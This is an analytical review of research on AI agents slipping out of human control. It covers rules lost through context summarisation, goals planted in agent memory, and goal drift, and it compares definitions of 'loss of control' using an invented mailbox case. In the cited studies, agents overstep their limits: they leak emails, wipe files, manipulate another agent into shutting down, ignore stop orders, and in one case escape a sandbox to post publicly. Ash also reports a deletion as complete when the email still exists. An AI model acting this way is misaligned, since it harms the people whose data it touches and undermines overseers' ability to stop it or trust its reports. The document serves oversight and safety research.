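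Where an operator puts a rule strongly affects whether an agent still follows it after its context is summarised. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in view. After one summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of trials, with rates from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. Chen then tested three of the models with the same rules in different places. Summarising did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the harness left intact. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message and by 45 when it came from a memory entry. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. But Chen expects real systems to lean towards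 short summaries too, because developers are usually advised to summarise aggressively for efficiency.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, offer an explanation of why summaries lose prohibitions so easily. They had models rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. The first summary omitted about one rule on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. More frequent summaries barely affected how well the programs worked. The agent could reread the unfinished program on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. So an operator who only checks whether the work is getting done may not notice that the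 agent has lost a restriction.

An investigator who finds a rule missing from an agent's summarised history needs to check whether the agent first broke the rule before or after the harness wrote the summary. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the cheating began before the first summary, so losing a rule in a summary can't have started it.

The loss is also fairly easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues had a small separate model read only the user's messages, collect any lasting instructions and attach them to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the instructions, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested.

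### How a goal outlasts a session

In OpenClaw, several text files hold the agent's instructions, its notes and a description of its owner. The harness adds these files to the prompt at every turn, and the agent can edit all of them, including its own instructions. By default, the harness also starts a new turn every 30 minutes, even if nobody is at the keyboard, and prompts the model to follow a checklist in one of the files. If the agent writes "finish setting up the email account" on that checklist, the harness will present that goal to the model 48 times a day until the line is removed.

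Keeping an agent's goal in a file is often useful. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that agents tend to choose steps that make sense locally but lead away from the overall objective, and that a written goal reduces this problem. But a file can just as effectively keep an agent working toward someone else's goal.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, each with its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), memory files, email, a command line and a Discord account. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. The researchers were looking for examples of failure, so the study shows that certain failures can happen but not how often.

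One researcher persuaded someone else's agent, Ash, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which agents should behave in special ways. On one, a security test day, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher told Ash to check what day it was, Ash read the document and sent another agent a manipulative email to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and gave the link to another agent unprompted.

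An agent's memory can contain false notes that no attacker planted. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes how an agent's error, once it is in memory, becomes a false premise each time the agent reads it back. If an agent wrongly noted that its user had approved some deletions, it would treat them as approved at the start of every later session.

An agent with memory can also fail to apply an earlier warning in a new conversation. A researcher changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash spotted this in the channel where it had already been talking with the researcher, because the account's ID number hadn't changed. In a new private channel, without that history, Ash accepted the name and wiped its own stored files when the researcher asked.

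Agents can pass goals to one another through any storage or channel they share, such as the message board the OpenAI agents had in the Hugging Face episode. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher asked two agents, Ash and Flux, to keep answering each other's messages, starting with a question about how agents coordinate. They continued for at least nine days and started a project of their own, designing a coordination protocol. Caution also spread between agents when one called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to probe their files, and Mira agreed to stop complying.

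However, these agents rarely gave themselves continuing tasks. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may be part of the reason, but the pattern continued after the researchers fixed the software. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can plant lasting goals in an agent than that agents develop such goals on their own.

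### Drifting with the goal still in view

An agent can also depart from its goal without losing any information. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated share portfolio with a stated goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. They measured goal drift by how far the share of the budget that each agent invested in line with its goal fell below that in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drift score of 0.2. They repeated each test with 20 random seeds, which varied details such as the messages the agent received.

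In the hardest tests, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its main goal and then go back to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of seeking profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were worse at selling the high-emission shares they already held than at choosing new shares.

The length of the history explained little of this drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They inferred that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

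Newer models do better on the simpler tests. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly drifted when emails and news reports were used to press them to abandon their goal. But several models did drift when they were given a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In the trading tests, some put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, where the task was to put a queue of patients in order.

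Switching a misbehaving agent to a better model may not fix the problem if the new model starts from the old one's history.

### What tools add

An agent's credential keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it, even after the job it was for is finished. Shapira and colleagues had their agents set up email accounts and send greetings around the laboratory. Later, a researcher with no authority over Ash, one of the agents, claimed to be short of time. Ash handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine.

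Permissions also combine, so an agent that may read a folder and send email can send the folder's contents to anyone, even if nobody considered the two permissions together. A command line adds the most capability, because it lets an agent write and start new programs. A researcher asked the agent Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and to watch the file for changes. Ash wrote two background scripts with no condition for stopping and reported that the setup was complete. Once started, the scripts ran without the model, so ending the conversation wouldn't have stopped them.

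Taking a tool away can make things worse. Another researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it looked for alternatives and mentioned that it could reset the whole account. The researcher, who didn't own the account, approved this twice. Ash then wiped its local email setup, which Ash's owner had to reinstall by hand. It claimed that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

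The owner could at least reinstall the software. Whether anyone can undo an agent's action often depends on things outside the agent. A deleted email may still be in a trash folder or a backup, but once an email is sent, someone else has a copy.

Agents don't always use all the access they have. An agent called Jarvis shared storage with its mail server, and a researcher argued at length that it should correct an email there directly. Jarvis refused every time. That was reassuring, but Jarvis still had access to the files, and a different model might have agreed, as might Jarvis if given a different argument.

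### Ten thousand steps

Long runs turn small risks into large ones. Suppose each step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unsanctioned action, meaning one outside what the operator asked for or allowed. (The figure is an illustration, not a measurement.) The chance of at least one such action in n steps is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

Over 10,000 steps, the chance of no unsanctioned action is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

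| Steps | Chance of at least one unsanctioned action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A hundred agents taking 100 steps each would also give 63%.

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk and that one bad step doesn't change the chance of another. Real steps share a history, which can make the true figure higher or lower than the formula's.

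Suppose that 99 runs in 100 are safe, but in the remaining one the agent has inherited a bad history and has a 1 in 100 chance of taking an unsanctioned action at each step. The average risk per step is still 1 in 10,000. The chance that a run of 10,000 steps contains any unsanctioned action is now only about 1%, but a bad run of that length will contain about 100 of them. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that failures can cluster like this.

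Now suppose a log file fills the disk once every 10,000 steps, and the agent always responds by deleting something it was told to keep. The average risk per step is again 1 in 10,000, but every 10,000-step run will contain a forbidden deletion.

The risk per step can also change during a run. If a summary drops a rule halfway through 10,000 steps and the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action rises from 63% to 99.6%. Short tests would not reveal this. Wang and colleagues saw no deletions in 100 sessions until the harness summarised the history, and Yue learned little about how the agent would handle a large inbox from weeks of using it on a small one.

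### Is it all the harness's fault?

The strongest objection is that a model does nothing by itself. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it "a brain in a vat" that can affect the world only through its harness. On this view, apparent rogue behavior is usually an ordinary system design fault, and an investigator should examine the harness before explaining the behavior as misalignment.

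Much of the evidence supports Haldar. Chen's rules survived when they were in a message that the harness preserved. Ash's owner could have recorded a permanent account ID in the agent's instructions, which would have made the impostor's display name much less useful. A harness could also have blocked the deletions until Yue pressed a button, so the summary's omissions wouldn't have mattered.

This shows where people can place limits, but not that the operator foresaw or chose what the agent did. Yue's harness ran every deletion, but she had asked for the opposite, and nothing in the harness's code singled out those emails.

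The faults can't always be assigned to the harness or the model alone, because the harness triggers the summary but a model writes it. Salle and colleagues ran different models in the same harness, with the same request to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. In one of Chen's comparisons, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

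Shapira and colleagues distinguish faults that better engineering would probably fix from a more basic fault. A language model receives its instructions and everything else it reads as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably tell an owner's order from a stranger's note. A harness can limit what a planted note leads to, for instance by preventing the agent from removing people from a server. But someone has to anticipate the harmful action or else withhold tools the agent needs for legitimate work.

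An agent's behavior is harder to anticipate when its abilities change as it works. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) cites Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, who points out that new capabilities and risks can arise during a long-running task. Alabi recommends a fresh assessment after each such change, covering the model's abilities, its tools and whether to let the task go on. Operators who skip this may well be negligent, but negligence means failing to foresee an outcome, not choosing it.

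### What to record about an agent

Before judging an episode, an investigator should record what the agent remembers, who can write to that memory, what the agent can reach and how long it runs alone. For the two agents described most fully above, the answers would look roughly like this:

| | Yue's mailbox agent | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| What does it remember? | A conversation that the harness summarises when it gets long, plus stored instruction files | Notes, daily logs and its own instructions, all in files that it can edit |
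| Who can write to that memory? | Yue, the agent, and the model that writes the summaries | Its owner, Ash itself, and in practice anyone who can persuade it to save something |
| What can it reach? | A real inbox, with the power to delete, through a command line | Email, Discord and a command line on its own virtual machine |
| How long does it run alone? | At least three minutes after Yue first questioned it, despite her orders to stop | Around the clock in principle, though people prompted most of its actions |

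The question "Who can write to that memory?" should cover linked documents as well as files. The owner could have read every line of Ash's memory file and seen only a harmless-looking link, while a stranger changed the linked document.

The record should describe the agent as it was during the episode, which may differ from how its operator set it up, and include any conversation still open at the time. When a researcher demanded that Ash forget certain people, Ash removed their names from its files and said the record of them was gone. But the names were still in the open conversation, and Ash later acknowledged knowing one of the people.

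## Choosing a definition of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for very different events, so even a complete record of an agent's memory and tools doesn't settle whether anyone lost control of it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who said that the phrase covers a "very wide spectrum". The paper adds that a chatbot getting round one of its restrictions is technically a loss of control, and so is a superintelligent agent resisting shutdown and acquiring resources around the world.

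An invented case helps compare the definitions. The owner of a mailbox asks an agent to suggest messages to delete, and to wait for approval before deleting anything. At 10:00 the agent starts deleting messages anyway. The owner orders it to stop at 10:02 and again at 10:05, and the agent ignores both orders. At 10:09 the owner reaches the computer and switches it off. By then the agent has deleted 4,000 messages. The owner restores all but 12, which had arrived since the last backup.

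### Five definitions and the word "or"

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research compared existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreed one. Four of the definitions they collected appear below, along with a newer one from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts that published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. The panel's wording comes from the press release for that brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

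| Where the definition appears | Short wording | Must recovery be out of reach? | Must the harm be large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | Yes, or nearly | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No | Yes, if one reads it with the Code's rules on systemic risk |
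| RAND's report on emergency preparedness | "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" | No | It must at least be potentially catastrophic |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, US Senate, 2025 | Any of seven kinds of conduct, such as acting against instructions | No | Only for one of the seven, on a plain reading |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system" | No | No |

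The EU and UN wordings both depend on how one reads "or". The mailbox owner couldn't direct the agent by typing, but could shut it down. The owner therefore lost control if losing any one of the listed abilities is enough, but not if people must lose all of them. In ordinary English, "cannot direct, constrain or stop" means that people can do none of the three, so the UN wording favours the second reading. The EU wording allows either.

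The word "reliably" also matters, because a power switch that worked once, after a nine-minute delay, may not be a reliable way to stop an agent. People stopped the Hugging Face break-in, but the UN panel found that this was no assurance that they can reliably keep agents under control.

The definition in the EU Code, which guides developers in complying with the AI Act, looks very broad on its own. Stix and colleagues point out that it could cover a model that cheats on a test, since the user can't reliably direct the model to do the task. They doubt that the drafters intended this. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

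The definition in the bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still. It includes breaking rules set by operators, going beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms. The last item on the list is unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity". On a plain reading, the harm condition applies only to that item, so an agent that merely goes beyond its intended scope meets the definition. The definition would be much narrower if an official applied the condition to the whole list.

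### Recovery and capability

People often lose control of things and then regain it. In aviation, as Stix and colleagues note, loss of control can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in road safety it can mean that a car leaves the driver's intended course. Drivers who recover from a skid still say they lost control. The 2025 Safety Report's wording excludes such cases.

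It also makes the answer depend on when somebody asks. By 10:05 the mailbox owner had tried the obvious method twice without success. An owner who didn't know where the computer was might have seen no clear path to regaining control then, even though one existed. An investigator working later knows which attempt succeeded.

Writers also disagree about how capable the AI must be. Some reserve the term "loss of control" for AI more intelligent than people, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". In the Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that loss-of-control scenarios would probably require agents to work alone for long periods, carry out complex plans and keep operating when people tried to shut them down. An agent would also need a tendency to use these abilities against people's intentions, and surroundings that gave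 it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents lost track of their progress on long tasks.

Seven months later, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Safety Report and the panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, differ partly because events had moved on, but also because the panel used a definition of loss of control that an agent can meet while people can still regain control. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI went from harmless to uncontrollable over the summer. According to the panel's page for the brief, it does not estimate the probability or timing of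 severe loss of control.

### Whose control, and what kind

Most of these definitions refer to "humans" or "anyone", which leaves open whose control matters. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view. They start from four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. Suppose somebody tells an agent to clear out an inbox:

- Under explicit control, it follows the order literally and deletes everything.
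- Under implicit control, it applies common sense and keeps messages that nobody has read yet.
- Under intention-based control, it works out what the person probably wants, and keeps the correspondence about their house purchase.
- Under delegated control, it clears the inbox without an order, because it believes the person would approve.

Yampolskiy argues that literal obedience is unsafe and that full delegation gives up control, so developers have to accept a tradeoff between safety and control somewhere between the two. Uuk and colleagues therefore define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They leave out explicit control partly because it isn't always possible. For example, no system can fully obey the order "Disobey my orders."

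This definition is an awkward fit for the mailbox case. The agent's developer might be able to steer the model well in general even though one customer can't stop one copy of it. Conversely, every customer might be satisfied, but the developer can no longer predict what the model will do next.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel's brief draws attention away from the company, much as Nguyen and colleagues objected to talk of "rogue" agents. The panel's definition doesn't have to do that, since people can be unable to stop an agent either because it resists them or because the company never installed a working stop command. The panel's press release also describes overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But the objection is a good reason to record who lost control separately from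 why they lost it.

### Staying within safety limits

Safety engineers say a controller has lost control when the system it controls goes outside its safety constraints, the limits the controller must keep it within. This definition doesn't depend on the AI's goals or intelligence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries in which analysts model an operation as a controller acting on a process, with sensors providing feedback. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses, and then set the safety constraints.

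For the mailbox, the loss to prevent is wanted mail disappearing permanently. One sensible constraint is that the agent deletes nothing without approval. The agent broke this constraint at 10:00, two minutes before the owner typed anything. Another sensible constraint is that every message has a backup copy. The system broke that one before the agent started, when the first of the 12 unsaved messages arrived.

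A definition based on constraints can identify a loss of control even when every part works as designed. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, decided the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system. The service was down for 13 hours. In their view the agent was working as designed, but the incident would still count as a loss of control if the agent had been under a constraint against deleting a live system.

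The weakness is that somebody has to choose the constraints. If nobody wrote them down before an episode, an investigator can reach almost any verdict by choosing them afterwards. Barrett and colleagues have also worked through only a simple case with one controller. They have not yet fully covered groups of agents or systems that modify themselves, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI that surpasses people.

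Their survey also mentions the view that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm in itself. On that view, the owner's nine minutes would matter even if the backup had been complete.

### Control as setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that writers discuss losing control without first defining control. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery.

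They built this definition from older work on control in engineering, management, psychology and the armed forces, and from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. Engineering definitions alone were too narrow for them, because a government or a schoolteacher can be in control without any physical levers. On their account, control has four requirements:

- The person or group must be able to set goals and change them.
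- They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over.
- They need what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is enough capacity to counter whatever gets in the way of the goal.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

The mailbox owner could still set goals, could see the messages disappearing and had decided to stop the agent, but the control loop failed at the intervention. Capacity was also a problem, because the agent was deleting about 444 messages a minute and the only method that worked stopped it seven minutes after the first order to stop. At a steady rate, it would have deleted about 3,100 of the 4,000 messages in that time. The agent's apparent goal of emptying the mailbox also conflicted with the owner's goal of choosing what to delete.

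By the end of the day, though, the owner had a usable mailbox again. Chin and colleagues would say people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. They describe a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time, and drivers who each want to complete a route. One driver can fail while the company still meets its goal. So anyone who says control was lost needs to specify who lost it and at what level.

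The definition also separates controlling an AI system from controlling the things people care about. People can lose control of those things without any AI gaining it. For example, if people flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges could lose the ability to decide cases properly even though every AI system did what its user asked. People might also keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling every AI system.

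Chin and colleagues deliberately leave it to whoever sets the goal to decide how reliable is reliable enough. Losing 12 of 4,000 messages is a loss of 0.3%, so an owner willing to lose 1% of the mail kept control of that goal, while an owner unwilling to lose any did not. The definition also applies to goals that fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long been possible. It is therefore more useful for explaining how somebody lost control than for deciding which episodes count as loss of control.

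### Grading events by damage

Stix and colleagues asked what researchers have in mind when they describe losing control, rather than what control is. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions, which came from the EU Code, the 2025 Safety Report, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The rest included two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war.

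They wanted to place each scenario by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both:

score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(550 trillion)

They then distinguished three degrees:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
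- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation to set the line. If the mail agent cost its owner $2,000 in time and lost correspondence, the episode scores 22.

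They don't regard deviations as loss of control. Their examples of deviations include a coding agent that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Their example of bounded loss is a published scenario in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and drastically slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow.

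The grades help distinguish a nuisance from a national emergency, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost figure for severity and persistence, so their graph doesn't separate a disaster that ends quickly from a smaller harm that nobody can stop. An agent that had copied itself to servers nobody could find, but had so far deleted only 12 emails, would rank as a deviation by cost, though most people would find it more alarming than that.

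Stix and colleagues also infer from the absence of small events in the 12 scenarios that "loss of control" excludes such events. But they chose works about the implications of future AI, whose writers have little reason to describe minor incidents such as losing an afternoon's email. The least expensive scenario cost $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so the scenarios are of little help in deciding where to set it. The US assessment itself used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

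They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries aren't exact. They left out gradual human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is.

### Handing over control gradually

Gradual disempowerment is a large omission, because people can lose control of an AI that doesn't resist them. The 2025 Safety Report distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work around or against human oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions until those decisions become too complex or opaque for them to supervise. People may delegate because of competition or because they trust the AI's judgement.

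Suppose the mail agent had behaved perfectly. Every morning it suggests deletions and waits for approval. For the first week the owner reads each list. After a month the owner approves the lists unread, and after a year can't say what the agent keeps or why. The agent has never disobeyed an order, and the owner could turn it off at any time, but the owner no longer knows when that would be a good idea.

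In their research on detecting loss of control, Bollinger and colleagues report that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what they have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give. Nobody can detect this from the agent's logs alone, so somebody has to watch how the operators respond. Other researchers fear the same process could happen across a whole society. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that economies, cultures and states could each drift away from what people want as AI takes over the work that gave people their influence, even if no AI system seeks power.

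The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not cover the year in which the owner left the lists unread, because the agent did nothing contrary to instructions. The UN panel's wording probably wouldn't either, since the owner could still stop the agent. Uuk and colleagues leave gradual delegation out of their evidence review and concentrate on AI that seeks power, because they consider a system that resists correction harder to recover from. Chin and colleagues' definition covers the case, because an owner who no longer checks the lists has stopped running the control loop.

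It's usually impossible to say exactly when such a loss happened. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" in which people may already be on course for serious harm before any damage appears. Someone judging such an episode should therefore describe the period over which oversight declined and give evidence of the decline, such as how often the owner opened the lists.

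### Was there any control to lose?

Some people reject the term "loss of control" because they think humans never had the control they are supposedly losing. Chin and colleagues discuss a strong version of this view by Watson and Brezovec, who argue that control was always a fantasy because nobody can command a complex system, such as a political system, from outside. In their view, people can only disturb the system and adapt to how it responds.

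Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, are very close to their own definition of control. They also point out that without the word it would be hard to distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who can't. This is a convincing defence of the concept. Control can be lost even if it was never complete, as when a parent loses the partial control they had over a teenager.

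The objection is more useful when applied to a particular agent. If typed orders had stopped the mail agent on previous days, the owner lost a form of control at 10:02. If typed orders had never worked while it was in the middle of a task, the owner never had that form of control and discovered this only then. The messages disappear either way, but in the first case the investigator should look for what changed that morning, and in the second for why anyone gave the agent a real mailbox without testing the stop command.

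Uuk and colleagues, following Yampolskiy, also argue that nobody can fully control a system that has any autonomy, because people can't fully predict it. If control had to be complete, people would have lost it the first time they let an agent choose its own next command. So a usable definition has to refer to a particular degree of control that people had, or should have had.

### The mail agent under each definition

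These are the verdicts on the original nine minutes:

| Definition | Did the owner lose control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | The owner had a way to regain control, and used it |
| EU Code | Yes if losing one ability is enough; no if the Code's rules on systemic risk apply | The agent ignored orders, but had no effect on the EU market |
| RAND | No | Oversight failed, but the consequences were not potentially catastrophic |
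| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, on a plain reading | The agent acted against its instructions and beyond its intended scope |
| UN scientific panel | Arguable | It depends on whether the power switch was a reliable way to stop the agent |
| Failure of implicit or intention-based control | Only if the developer also couldn't predict or steer the agent | The definition concerns the developer's control, not the owner's |
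| Safety limits | Yes, from 10:00 | The agent deleted messages without approval |
| Setting and reaching goals | Yes over what to delete; mostly no over having a usable mailbox | People can lose control at one level and keep it at another |
| Apollo Research's three degrees | No; it was a deviation | The damage was far below $1.4 billion and easy to contain |

Changing one fact at a time shows what each verdict depends on. If the agent had been running in a data centre and neither the owner nor the provider could find a way to end it, the UN panel's definition would clearly apply. The 2025 Safety Report's definition would probably apply too if nobody could see how to regain control, even if the agent deleted nothing more. If instead the backup had failed and the owner had lost all 4,000 messages for good, the damage would be much worse, but neither verdict would change because the owner would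 have had the same ability to stop the agent.

### False alarms and late alarms

A broad definition can make loss of control seem routine. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched over 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system appears to pursue its own ends covertly, between October 2025 and March 2026. Bollinger and colleagues, who report this figure, also write that they couldn't validate their own framework against real loss-of-control incidents because nobody had confirmed any. A newspaper could therefore accurately report 698 loss-of-control incidents or none, depending on whether its definition included incidents related to scheming.

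Stix and colleagues worry that people who are warned too often about minor faults will dismiss the serious risk as speculation. They are right that a problem with an agent in someone's mailbox shouldn't be announced in the same terms as a problem with one in a power grid. An overseer also learns little about what to do next from a definition that covers every ignored instruction.

But a narrow definition can keep people from recognizing loss of control until it is too late to act. The 2025 Safety Report's definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, and the best evidence of that is that they have tried the available paths and failed. By then, an agent that could copy itself or lock people out might have done so. A definition based on damage has a similar problem, because the damage may come long after people lost the ability to prevent it. Stix and colleagues accept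 that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, which is a good reason to investigate them even if they aren't called loss of control.

It makes sense to use a broad definition for deciding what to record and investigate, and a narrow one for declaring an emergency. For an individual episode, the UN panel's definition is the best starting point, because an investigator can test whether people could direct, limit and stop an agent. The investigator doesn't need a theory of the agent's motives or have to wait for a catastrophe. The definition still needs a statement of how quickly and by what means a stop must work to be reliable, and an addition to cover gradual delegation. The investigator should report damage separately, so that avoiding harm by luck isn't mistaken for good control.

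### Stating which definition a judgement uses

An investigator judging whether an agent is out of control should state which definition they used, whose control they assessed, over what, and for what period. They should also report which ways of intervening failed, which worked, and what people recovered afterwards. Ideally, they choose the definition before examining the logs, since it's easy to prefer a narrow one when their own company ran the agent. A report to a regulator has to use the categories the law sets, but the investigator can still add these details.

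For the mailbox, the judgement might be:

> From 10:02 to 10:09 the owner could not stop the agent by typing, but switching off the computer worked. If we read the UN panel's definition as requiring a stop that works within one minute, the owner temporarily lost control of the agent. The incident was not a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's 2025 definition, and it was a deviation on Apollo Research's scale. The owner permanently lost 12 messages.

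The investigator chose the one-minute limit, and another investigator might reasonably allow ten minutes. Readers who disagree can see the limit and work out their own verdict. If tests later show that typed orders had never stopped this agent during a task, the investigator should replace "a temporary loss of the owner's control" with a statement that the owner had never had a quick way to stop it.

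## Establishing what the agent was authorised to do

In the mailbox example, the owner had told the agent to wait for approval, so it clearly overstepped. If the owner had instead written "clear out the junk", the same 4,000 deletions might have been what the owner wanted or a gross misreading of the request. Whether an action is unsanctioned depends on the scope somebody set, so an investigator can't call it unsanctioned until they know that scope.

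Public accounts often leave out what the agent was authorised to do. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews several break-ins by AI agents. One of its open questions is what the prompts said, because outsiders who haven't seen them can't easily tell a model's own behaviour from the effect of badly specified limits.

### A pull request on GitHub

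OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But under the contest's instructions, entrants submit a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, got out and opened the pull request.

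In this case, the agent's instructions, its permissions and what it was able to do were all different. OpenAI had told the agent to use Slack. It had not permitted the agent to reach GitHub, since the sandbox was there to block outside access, but the flaw made the upload possible anyway.

People defending an agent often mistake access ("it had access") or silence ("nobody told it not to") for permission. Even real permission to use something doesn't cover every use of it. In a later test, the same OpenAI model noticed that a computing resource was missing and began logging in to other machines under its owner's name. It had access to those machines, but that didn't make searching them part of its job. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. OpenAI could find no good reason for any of this.

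The pull request was unauthorised however the instructions are read, but OpenAI doesn't quote the prompt or the model's reasoning for choosing GitHub over Slack. The model may have weighed the two instructions and chosen to follow the contest's. Or it may have forgotten the one about Slack, since OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record submissions cite it.

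### Apollo's framework and a false police tip

Stix and colleagues, whose three degrees of loss of control were defined earlier, also offer a framework for limiting what an agent can do. It covers the agent's affordances, its permissions to use them, and its deployment context, meaning its intended use and the environment it runs in.

This section concentrates on an agent's context, affordances and permissions because an operator can change them today, whereas researchers still understand little about how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. The operator should ask whether the context is high-stakes, as a power grid would be, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. For each tool or other affordance, the operator should ask whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. The operator should grant only the permissions the task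 requires.

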